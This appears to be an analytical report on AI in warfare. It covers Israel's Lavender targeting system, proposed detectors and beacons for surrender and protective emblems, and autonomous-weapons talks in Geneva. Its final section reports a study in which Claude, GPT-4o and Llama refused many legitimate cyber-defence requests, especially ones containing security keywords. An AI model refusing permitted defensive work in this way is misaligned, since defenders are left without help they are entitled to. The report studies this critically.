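In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to bomb a particular person at home had to check evidence that the person was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and find out when he was there. The list of such targets held a few dozen names. After 7 October, the officers say, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target, whatever his rank. But it had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who most of them were.

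Lavender's developers reportedly gave it records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The system identified characteristics those members shared, searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it was listed as a potential target. At its peak, the list reportedly held 37,000 people, about one resident in 62.

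Nobody outside the military has a full list of the characteristics. A 2021 book by the then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar "target machine" and gives some examples: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. If Lavender used such clues, the war would have made them less reliable. On 13 October, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours (Human Rights Watch, 2024), after which a new address was poor evidence that someone was a militant.

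Human Rights Watch also examined a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI, who described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used *positive-unlabeled learning*, which trains a model on confirmed members of one class and a large pool of people whose class is unconfirmed. The model has no confirmed civilians to learn from, so its score measures how closely a person resembles the confirmed members. This can work well if those members are representative. But if Israel had mostly tracked senior members, Lavender was trying to identify junior fighters by their resemblance to commanders.

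Only part of this account has support beyond the anonymous officers.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| A tool ranks people by their similarity to known militants | A Unit 8200 officer in the 2023 lecture, and the anonymous officers |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers |
| A sample check found 90% of the names correct | Anonymous officers |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One anonymous source who worked with the team that trained Lavender |
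| Officers lowered the threshold on days without targets | One anonymous senior officer, "B." |
| Reviewers only confirmed that the target was male | Several anonymous officers; the figure of 20 seconds comes from B. |

### How the category widened

Hamas both governed Gaza and fought from it, so the people who worked for it included police officers and rescue workers. The source who worked with the data team told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. He worried that, whether or not one thought those workers deserved to die, including them would teach Lavender to treat a civilian pattern of communication as suspicious.

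Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of fighters, 80% of civil defence workers and 1% of residents overall regularly call a rescue control room. If the training list contains only fighters, people on it are 5 times as likely as residents overall to make such calls. If one in ten people on the list is a civil defence worker and the rest are fighters, 12.5% make such calls, which is 12.5 times the overall rate. The model would then treat the calls as much stronger evidence that someone is an operative, and an ambulance driver who calls the same control room would score higher although nobody put him on the list.

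According to the officers, Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Better records could correct cases of mistaken identity caused by a shared nickname or a second-hand phone. But more accurate call records would not distinguish a fighter from a policeman who talks to Hamas officials all day for his job, because their calls may actually be similar.

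The threshold also varied, according to B., who said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Lowering the threshold means accepting weaker evidence that someone is an operative, whereas broadening the training list changes what "operative" means. B. seems to conflate the two. He said that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the machine then produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers", who in his view helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. It is unclear whether anyone retrained the model at those times or whether officers accepted lower scores. An officer can quickly raise a threshold again, but a loose definition in the training data affects every score until someone retrains the model.

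Demand for targets was intense. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth about a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war. The army's chief of staff said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000 and was told that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000. These figures include buildings, so they do not measure how much the army used Lavender, but they help explain why B. remembers superiors shouting for more targets. An army that can move the threshold can meet such a demand by changing who counts as a target.

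### "Affiliated with Hamas" and the law

The IDF told the Guardian that a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or directly participates in hostilities. "Affiliated with Hamas" is a much looser description. One of Abraham's sources asked whether it covers a man who draws no salary from Hamas but helps with "all sorts of things", or a former member.

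Lawyers also disagree about who counts as a member of an armed group. Under Melzer's test of a continuous combat function, a recruiter or financier who never fights remains a civilian. Some military lawyers reject this test because an enemy may attack a uniformed army's cooks and clerks, and they see no reason to protect an irregular force's clerks better. Melzer answers that armies formally enlist people and put them in uniform, while irregular groups often do neither, so what a person does is the best evidence that he belongs. The IDF's statement refers to membership without mentioning a combat function, which suggests that the IDF takes the wider view.

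Israel's Supreme Court was more demanding in its 2006 judgment on targeted killing, *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*. It treated the militants in question as civilians who lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, and it did not count general financial or logistical support as direct participation. It also required well-founded information about the person before an attack.

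The table compares the looser label with the two views of membership. Any civilian can also lose protection for as long as he takes a direct part in the fighting, but only the last row covers that case.

| Person | Affiliated with Hamas? | Lawful target on Melzer's view? | Lawful target if membership of the military wing is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter in the military wing, asleep at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
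| Military wing's accountant, who never fights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Police officer with no role in the military wing | Probably | No | No |
| Civil defence worker | Reportedly, at times | No | No |
| Former fighter who has left for good | Perhaps | No | No |
| Fighter too badly wounded to defend himself | Yes | No | No |
| Shopkeeper with no tie to Hamas, carrying ammunition to its fighters at the front | No | Yes, while he does so | Yes, while he does so |

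The accountant's status therefore depends on the argument over membership, but the rescue worker's does not. Police officers are harder to classify in practice, because some may also serve in the military wing. After its 2008–09 war in Gaza, Israel argued that many did. But that is a reason to check whether a particular officer has a second role, which his employer and his phone calls will not establish.

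Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that facial recognition software can establish who someone is, but not whether he is a civilian or *hors de combat* (out of the fight). A name on a list has the same limit, because a fighter's legal protection changes when a shell takes off his leg, even though his identity does not.

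Human Rights Watch objects that scoring a whole population creates a presumption that some people are targets, when the law presumes they are civilians. The objection seems right if the score alone is enough for an attack. If the score only decides whose file an analyst opens, the legal presumption can still hold, as long as the analyst is free to close the file.

### What the ten per cent error rate measured

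About two weeks into the war, the officers say, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the list. At that accuracy, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would be wrongly labeled.

But a name counted as correct if it agreed with the label. A rescue worker whom the checkers regarded as affiliated with Hamas would have counted as a success for Lavender, although nobody could lawfully target him. Abraham's article is not entirely consistent about what the checkers asked. It first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and later describes the other 10% as people outside the military wing. If the checkers asked about membership of the military wing, fewer people whom it was unlawful to target would have counted as correct. Those people would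 still have included former members wrongly listed as current ones, wounded fighters and, on Melzer's view, accountants.

Nobody has published the size of that gap. If, for illustration, 20% of the 33,300 correctly labelled people were affiliated with Hamas but were not lawful targets, they would add 6,660 people to the 3,700 wrongly labelled, for a total of 10,360, or 28% of the list. In general, if e is the share of the list that is wrongly labelled and u is the share of the rest whom the law protects, the share of unlawful targets is e + (1 − e)u. With e at 10%, the total is 14.5% if u is 5% and 46% if u is 40%. The formula holds only if nobody wrongly labelled is a lawful target for some other reason.

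Correcting every labelling error would raise the system's measured accuracy from 90% to 100% and remove 3,700 names. Of the 33,300 people left, 6,660, or one in five, would still not be lawful targets.

The reported accuracy was still far better than chance. An internal Israeli database later listed 47,653 people as active in the two military wings, about 2% of Gaza's population. If 90% of the people Lavender named belonged to that group, it found members more than 40 times as often as random selection from the population would have. That would make it very useful for deciding which files to read first. The comparison is rough because the database dates from 2025 and the armed groups recruited during the war.

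A sample check also applies only to the list the sample came from. If staff checked the list at one threshold and officers later lowered it, the added names would have had lower scores and probably a higher error rate. Suppose the original list had 25,000 names, 10% of them wrong, and a lower threshold added 12,000 more, 30% of them wrong. The full list would then contain 6,100 labelling errors, or 16%, while officers still quoted the 10% from the original check.

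In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* argued that armies are adopting AI faster than they test it. Lavender's reported check shows that the choice of test matters too. The army could have taken the same several hundred names and asked whether it could lawfully attack each person that day, allowing "unknown" as an answer and counting it as civilian. A sample of 400 would normally give the share of unlawful targets to within 4 or 5 percentage points. Checking each name would have been harder, because the checkers would have needed to find out what each man did. The army would also have had to repeat the check whenever the threshold or the definition changed.

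### Twenty seconds to check for a man's voice

The officers say that after the army approved the list, it required only an estimate of civilian deaths and confirmation that the target was male before bombing a junior suspect's home. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the software had probably made a mistake. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day and "had zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

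The check would catch a phone that a fighter had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother or son. B. said that phones passed to other men or boys caused most of Lavender's mistakes. A man's voice also would not show whether he was a fighter or a policeman, or any other difference between men that matters under the law of war.

Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days. An officer who defended the practice said that a junior militant did not justify the time, and that in war you accept the margin of error and "live with it". Delay can lead to deaths if the target is about to fire a rocket. But another source was surprised by orders to bomb houses to kill soldiers "whose importance in the fighting was so low." If these men mattered so little, the army could more easily have taken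 the time to check who they were.

B. said in his defence that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair point about grieving soldiers, but it does not show that the mechanism was better than a calm analyst's review of the evidence, which the army says it requires.

A mistake about one man could also kill his whole family. The officers say tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a marked man came home, usually at night. Two of them said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The law requires attackers to weigh expected civilian deaths against the attack's military advantage, and killing a rescue worker brings no such advantage. The IDF denies using fixed allowances and says it assesses each strike individually.

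### The military's account

The IDF's fullest reply is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives. According to the IDF, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says that an entry in the database cannot be the sole basis for calling someone a target, and that such tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

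Most of this concerns what the rules require, while the officers describe what people did, so both accounts could be true. An officer who listened for a man's voice would also not have relied on the score as the "sole basis", though it is hard to see how that check could meet the IDF's further requirement of an independent examination.

The accounts conflict most sharply over whether such a tool exists. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist." But in the lecture, the Unit 8200 officer described a system that finds dangerous people by their likeness to known militants, and said it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. That system may not have been Lavender, but the IDF's denial covers any such system. The officer supported the IDF on another point, saying that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions"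 in the end.

Analysts outside the military have tried to reconcile the two accounts. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the IDF has used the tools more for speed than for accuracy. That fits the officers' account of the early weeks, but may not describe the whole war. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, mainly because the army wanted to save bombs. Another said that everyone Lavender marked went into the tracking systems a few weeks later, when ground forces entered Gaza. They disagree about when the practice peaked, and nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

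### The death toll and the NAZA film

In August 2025, +972 Magazine published *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. The reporters obtained figures from the classified database of 47,653 names. As of May 2025, it listed about 8,900 of those people as certainly or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry counted 53,000 deaths. If everyone else who died was a civilian, civilians made up 83% of the dead.

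The civilian share of deaths does not show how often Lavender was wrong, because it includes people killed in ground fighting and in strikes that had nothing to do with Lavender. Even a flawless list would produce the same share if each strike killed one operative and five of his relatives or neighbours. The reporters' sources also said that the database left out unidentified fighters and people who fought without belonging to either group. Counting them would lower the civilian share, while counting deaths missing from the ministry's total could raise it. The army did not dispute the figures at first, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why.

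The investigation also found that troops recorded people as terrorists after killing them. A battalion in Rafah killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, but one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," said an intelligence source who had accompanied troops. These were human reports from the field, so a label can be stretched this way without software. Such records would do further damage if they were used as training data, although there is no evidence that they were.

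The film *NAZA* revived the dispute in September 2026. In it, 24 disguised members of Israel's military and intelligence services describe the bombing of Gaza. The title is the army's acronym for the civilian deaths it expects from a strike. In *‘NAZA’*, an article about the film, its directors Abraham and Szor (2026) call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, interviewees say that software analysed the call patterns of known Hamas members and then searched tens of thousands of monitored phones for similar patterns. This matches the 2024 account but is not fully independent confirmation, because Yuval Abraham reported both and some of the sources may be the same.

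The IDF replied that nobody could verify the service and role of an interviewee who described a strike approved at the risk of 500 civilian deaths (Ynet, *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths*, 2026). In a longer rebuttal, it denied letting AI select targets (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026). It also argued that the witnesses were not fully qualified to testify (Shapiro, *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, 2026). *NAZA’s allegation of a system* (Grobman, 2026) makes the best version of this argument, that intelligence staff saw only part of the process and their work was an input to a commander's decision. But an officer who marked names would have known how long he spent on each one, even if he did not know what happened to them afterwards.

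Legal critics differ in how much they take as proven. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Andersin is more careful and makes most of her conclusions conditional on the reporting being correct, though she says a 20-second check could never satisfy the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. But even she states one figure more strongly than Abraham's sources did, writing that Lavender produced "at least 37,000" recommendations in six weeks when they gave 37,000 as the peak.

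According to the Israeli newspaper Maariv, the Guardian says its investigation drew on classified documents and more than 100 sources, and rejects the description of the film's witnesses as junior officers. Documents could settle more than further interviews would. The IDF could release the threshold for each day of the war, the written definition of "operative" that the trainers used, and the time analysts spent on each name, all without identifying any source or target.

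## Proposals for machines to recognise surrender and protective emblems

An enemy soldier is protected from attack as soon as he clearly surrenders, though he is still in the same uniform and trench and his rifle may be lying beside him. A targeting system that correctly labelled him "soldier" a second earlier will still apply that label, and the label will still be correct, even though attacking him is now unlawful.

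This matters most for *autonomous weapons*, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. With a decision-support system such as Maven, a person approves the attack and may notice a white flag. Engineers and lawyers have suggested three ways to protect people from a weapon that nobody is watching. The weapon could carry software that recognises surrender and protective emblems such as the red cross. Protected people and places could transmit a signal. Armies could also restrict such weapons to attacking military objects, such as radars.

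### What counts as surrender

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects soldiers who are captured, badly wounded or clearly surrendering, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It does not prescribe a gesture for surrender. Soldiers raise their hands, wave a white cloth or lay down their weapons, and on camera any of these can be confused with something else, such as a man raising his arms to shield his face from the drone.

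Another worry is false surrender, which looks the same as real surrender until the attack. Article 37 forbids using it to kill, injure or capture an enemy. A weapon would have to recognise a clear signal of surrender and detect whether the man then reached for his rifle, but it would not have to determine whether he was sincere.

Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. If "the circumstances" include the weapon's own sensors, an army could reduce its duties by fitting worse sensors. It seems more reasonable to ask what a careful soldier would have noticed with equipment the army could practicably have used. Shoker and Dorsey make a similar point about decision-support systems in *Testing the Limits*, arguing that the legal standard can rise when technology makes an extra precaution feasible.

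When unusual conditions of combat prevent troops from evacuating a prisoner, the Protocol requires them to release him and take feasible precautions for his safety. This partly answers the common objection that nobody can surrender to a machine that cannot take prisoners, since a drone could release someone by flying away.

### Sparrow's argument and the replies

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that an army may ethically use an autonomous weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender if its targets have little opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. Weapons with more autonomy, or with a long time between release and impact, will remain controversial until they can recognise surrender.

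Sparrow's time limit largely answers the objection that artillery shells cannot accept a surrender either, yet armies use them lawfully. A shell is in the air for seconds or minutes, whereas the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars, can search for two and a half hours, according to a description cited by Sari (2026) in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and many soldiers could decide to surrender in that time.

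The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot can risk holding its fire when a frightened soldier cannot, because the robot has no life to protect. This is an advantage only if the robot can recognise when it should hold its fire.

Human attackers also fail at this. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in Ukraine where a drone under human control throughout dropped grenades on an apparently injured soldier. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians, the vast majority because of human error. Attackers missed signs that civilians were present, or mistook civilians for combatants, sometimes by reading hostile intent into ordinary behaviour. An imperfect machine could therefore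 still improve on people, though confirming this would require measuring how often each makes mistakes.

### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

In the best-known cases of soldiers surrendering to machines in Ukraine, a human operator recognised the surrender on a video feed. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, the Russian soldier Ruslan Anitin gestured to a Ukrainian drone from a trench. The Wall Street Journal reported that the drone's crew decided to spare him and sent him a note telling him to follow the drone, which led him to Ukrainian lines.

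In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and its surviving defenders without sending in infantry. Remotely controlled robots carrying explosives had attacked the position. As another robot approached, the Russians put up a sign saying they wanted to surrender, and drones guided them to Ukrainian soldiers.

These cases are evidence against the claim that surrendering to a machine is impossible in practice. Recognition had to be flexible, since one man used improvised gestures and the others used a written sign. A detector trained only on raised hands might have missed both. The cases do not show how often operators miss or ignore a surrender, because an army has more reason to publish its successes than its failures.

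Ukraine has also told Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone through a state project called "I Want to Live". A soldier can make contact beforehand and arrange a time and place. The drone operator then knows he intends to surrender before seeing him on camera.

### Training a detector

Hinck and colleagues propose automating some of that operator's judgement. Developers would collect video of fighters, wounded people and people surrendering from the internet and military archives, with equal amounts from day and night and from ordinary and thermal cameras. After people had labelled the video, a model would learn from it to classify each person's state by *pose estimation*, which works out posture from the position of the body in an image. If the model classified someone as protected, the weapon would abort the attack or refer the decision to its operator.

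They did not build or test such a detector. They illustrate the problem with eight images from drone videos on YouTube. Five show wounded or dead people or a stretcher team, and three show soldiers in hiding. A wounded man and a man waiting in ambush may both lie still in a ditch, which is an example of the perceptual aliasing described at the start of the report. Earlier footage of an explosion knocking one of them down might distinguish them, but a weapon that has just arrived would not have that footage.

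Hinck and colleagues also define protection too broadly. At one point they include every situation except active participation in fighting. That would cover a soldier asleep in his barracks, whom an enemy may lawfully attack. An army would probably reject a detector trained to that definition, and a developer who narrowed the definition would have to decide how to label every doubtful video.

Protective emblems have fixed shapes, like the road signs that cars already recognise, so they seem easier to identify than surrender. But dust, cloud and darkness can hide them, and Devitt and colleagues point out that a coloured marking may not stand out on the infrared sensors that many military aircraft use. A weapon's sensors can therefore miss a red cross painted on a roof, even when its software would recognise the emblem.

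A drone may have only a few seconds to respond to a surrender. Hinck and colleagues estimate that a system can recognise predefined signs or symbols at about 100 metres. At an assumed diving speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 3.6 seconds. In that time, the software has to find the person, interpret the gesture and turn the drone away.

Much depends on what a weapon does after it detects a possible surrender. In a hypothetical attack, autonomous drones are about to strike 1,000 soldiers, of whom 20 are surrendering. A detector recognises 90% of the surrenders and wrongly flags 2% of the other 980 soldiers. It saves 18 people and misses 2, and it interrupts about 20 lawful attacks. If the drones could circle while a person looked at video of each flagged soldier, operators would have only about 38 cases to check.

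But armies want autonomy partly because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, so the human check may be missing when it is most needed. Without that check, the drone would have to spare everyone it flagged. Once soldiers learned this, more of them would raise their hands. If a tenth of the 980 did so and the detector flagged 90% of those, it would spare about 106 fighters to save the same 18 people. Some commanders would switch the detector off. Others might accept the loss, since breaking off a drone attack puts none of their own soldiers in immediate danger.

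### What current tests leave out

According to an article in Just Security, the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article argues that the department's tests therefore fail to check for protective emblems. It also says that emblems "appear to be absent" from the data used to train military models, or that the models treat them as background. This last claim is a judgement by outsiders, who offer no test results and cannot see most of the training data.

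A model could plausibly mistake aid workers for combatants, because much of the available battlefield data shows combat and lawful targets. Aid workers can also resemble soldiers in ways a model is likely to detect. They travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, work from secure compounds and talk regularly to armed groups. Many display their organisation's logo instead of a red cross, so a detector for the official emblems would not recognise them.

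The article proposes a pass-or-fail test in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protective emblem is present. Commanders would also have to confirm that someone had validated the system for the aid groups and civilian conditions in their region. This is a sensible first step that would take little effort. The test should also include identical vehicles without emblems, because software that never recommended striking any lorry would pass a test that used only marked ones.

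Shoker and Dorsey want governments to prove before deployment that targeting systems can operate within the law, instead of waiting for others to find evidence of harm. Their argument concerns decision-support systems, but it applies at least as strongly to a weapon that nobody can correct after launch. Human Rights Watch says that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. For example, a surrender detector trained on data from trenches in Ukraine might do badly in a city.

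### Transmitting a signal

A beacon works regardless of what the weapon's camera can see. In Hinck and colleagues' design, a hospital transmits a radar signal. The weapon uses the signal and its own GPS position to work out where the hospital is, then checks a database for a protected site at that location. If it finds one, it sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. Once the tag replies, the weapon must stop its attack and leave the area.

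Past attacks on hospitals suggest that transmitting their protected status directly to weapons could help. Devitt and colleagues describe strikes by the Saudi-led coalition on hospitals in Yemen, and by the United States on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. These hospitals had reported their locations, displayed a red crescent and been put on lists of places not to attack. Many of the strikes were arranged at short notice, when crews may not have checked the lists properly. With direct transmission, the weapon would receive this information without crews having to check a list.

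Such a system could also fail in new ways. An enemy could jam the beacon, or the weapon might be unable to reach the database, in which case Hinck and colleagues would have a person decide. An army could also put a beacon on an ammunition store. This would be harder to expose than a painted red cross, because a radio signal doesn't show up in photographs and the operators of a drone that turned away might never learn why.

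The proposed remedy for misuse is a digital certificate, like those browsers use to check websites, which a neutral body such as the Red Cross could issue and revoke. Engineers would have to shorten the certificate, because a standard one takes up one or two kilobytes and a simple unpowered tag holds about one. The larger difficulty is political, because every country would have to fit its weapons with the right receivers, and one that wanted to ignore the beacons could disable the feature and blame a software fault.

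None of this helps a soldier who decides to surrender, since he is unlikely to be carrying a radar transmitter. For people on the move, Hinck and colleagues suggest putting tags on weapons instead. A drone would treat anyone without a tagged weapon as protected. A soldier could then surrender by dropping his rifle and walking away from it, if the drone could locate the tag precisely enough to detect that he had done so.

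Tagging weapons puts the burden of proof on the attacker, as does the law's presumption of civilian status. But soldiers would carry transmitters that reveal their positions to the enemy from up to about two kilometres away. Few armies would agree to that, and anyone who removed the tag would become invisible to the drones. The tag also shows only that a weapon is present. It would mark a shopkeeper carrying a rifle to protect his family and miss an unarmed scout directing artillery.

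### Attacking only military objects

The third proposal came in the 2000s from John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy research centre. He suggested that armed robots should attack the enemy's weapons and leave the people using them to human soldiers, so that the robots would not have to judge people. Some existing systems come close to this. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service on warships since 1980, shoots down incoming missiles, so it does not need to recognise surrender.

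The Harpy's target category is also unusually reliable because, as Sari explains, the weapon recognises its target by the feature that defines the category. It compares radar signals with a stored library of enemy air-defence systems and dives on a radar whose signal matches. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the drone aborts the attack. A crew can therefore stop the attack by switching off the radar, whether they want to surrender or only to survive it.

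Restricting weapons to military objects gives the weapons no information about people, so it works best when the objects have nobody inside or nearby. Most military objects do not meet this condition. A tank is a lawful target, but its crew may be climbing out with their hands up, and a weapon that records only "tank" will not detect their surrender. The table compares what each proposal would require of someone who wanted to avoid an attack.

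| Proposal | Information added | Who is at risk when it fails | What a person must do to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Visible emblem, injury or gesture | Anyone the camera misses or misreads | Display the sign where the weapon can see it |
| Beacon | Transmitted claim of protection | People in a hospital whose signal does not get through | Obtain a beacon and keep it working |
| Tagged weapons | Presence of a registered weapon | Soldiers facing fighters who removed their tags, and people near someone else's tag | Stay away from tagged weapons |
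| Military objects only | None about people | Crew and bystanders | Stay away from the object |

Limiting autonomous weapons to uncrewed objects seems the safest of these ways to protect soldiers who surrender, because it does not rely on an untested detector or the enemy's cooperation. But armies would lose much of what they want from the technology. Beacons are more promising for hospitals, which stay in one place and have electricity, as long as a missing signal never counts as evidence that a building is a lawful target.

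### Verifying a target after launch

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. Sari divides this duty into four parts. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the target is legally a military one, and confirm that the person or object about to be hit is the one those findings are about. He calls the last part individuation.

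An operator who activates an autonomous weapon can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but that decision does not establish whether an object the sensor later detects is a launcher or a lorry. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object selected, so the operator cannot fulfil it when activating the weapon. He cites war crimes cases in support. In the appeal of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević, the judges required a case-by-case assessment of whether attacks were lawful and refused to decide this from the character of the zones where they took place.

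Denmark's and Norway's military manuals similarly say that the attacker must keep reassessing a target until the attack, so putting someone on an approved target list does not fulfil the duty.

Sari mainly disagrees here with the ICRC, which suggests that the operator must complete verification before launch and holds that nobody may delegate a legal assessment to a machine. If Sari is right, an autonomous weapon always performs part of the verification itself, though the Harpy performs only a small part. Sari contrasts the Harpy with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets from learned visual features. If such a weapon searched an area for artillery, the accuracy of its target selection would depend on how well those features matched what makes an object a lawful target.

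Sari's argument concerns objects as much as people, but it is stronger for people because they can surrender. A lorry correctly identified before launch will still be one on impact, but a soldier may have surrendered in the meantime. The operator cannot settle the soldier's status in advance, because the category "enemy soldier" includes both lawful targets and people the law protects. The Protocol also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection. If the weapon cannot detect surrender and has no link to its operator, the attacker cannot find out that a soldier has surrendered.

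An army that sends a weapon that will be out of contact has chosen that limitation. This weakens a defence that supporters of these weapons could offer, that the law demands only what is feasible and nothing more is feasible once the weapon is out of contact. Human Rights Watch makes a similar argument about speed in targeting, that a force cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse.

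Someone also has to choose how certain the weapon must be, and governments disagree. Norway requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". The United States asks for an honest belief held in good faith, which is hard to program into a drone. Sari thinks looking for one fixed threshold is a mistake, because the right level depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do. A commander can apply that approach more easily than a programmer can.

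### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The chair of their expert group said in a UN transcript that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reports that the text defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners objected that it did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people directly, the kind a soldier might try to surrender to.

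The definition has a gap that affects surrender. The group's draft of June 2026, which Sari analyses, covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, but excluded a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined its specific target. A drone that an operator had locked onto one soldier would fall outside the definition, even if it flew the last kilometre on its own while he stood with his hands up.

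On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that states begin negotiating a treaty, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a group of seven countries had wanted the draft a year sooner.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) relays Swiss press reports that nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but that the United States was among those that opposed a specific mandate for such talks. Some states had also objected to the word "negotiate", and in the early hours of 21 November the states settled for beginning "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots'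 pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down". Thöni said the coming talks should work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate.

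## Language models that refuse network defenders

A student defending a computer network and a criminal breaking into it may ask a language model the same question, such as how a piece of malware survives a restart. A model that refuses both stops the attacker but also denies the defender help. *Over-refusal* is when a language model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) measured how often this happens to people protecting computer systems.

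The 2,390 requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 received the requests: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Claude refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
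| With a security keyword | 30.5% |
| Without a security keyword | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (tightening a computer's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

### Keywords and refusals

The keyword list has eleven entries, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass". Models refused requests containing a keyword 2.72 times as often as requests without one. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but they only divided the requests by whether they contained a keyword, and students who write "exploit" may also be asking for riskier things. Isolating a keyword's effect would require contrast pairs, which are versions of the same request with and without the word.

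The keywords also explain fewer refusals than the headline figure suggests. The published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained any of the eleven keywords and that models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals were of requests without a keyword. Models refused system hardening at a higher rate than any other task, although it requires little attack vocabulary.

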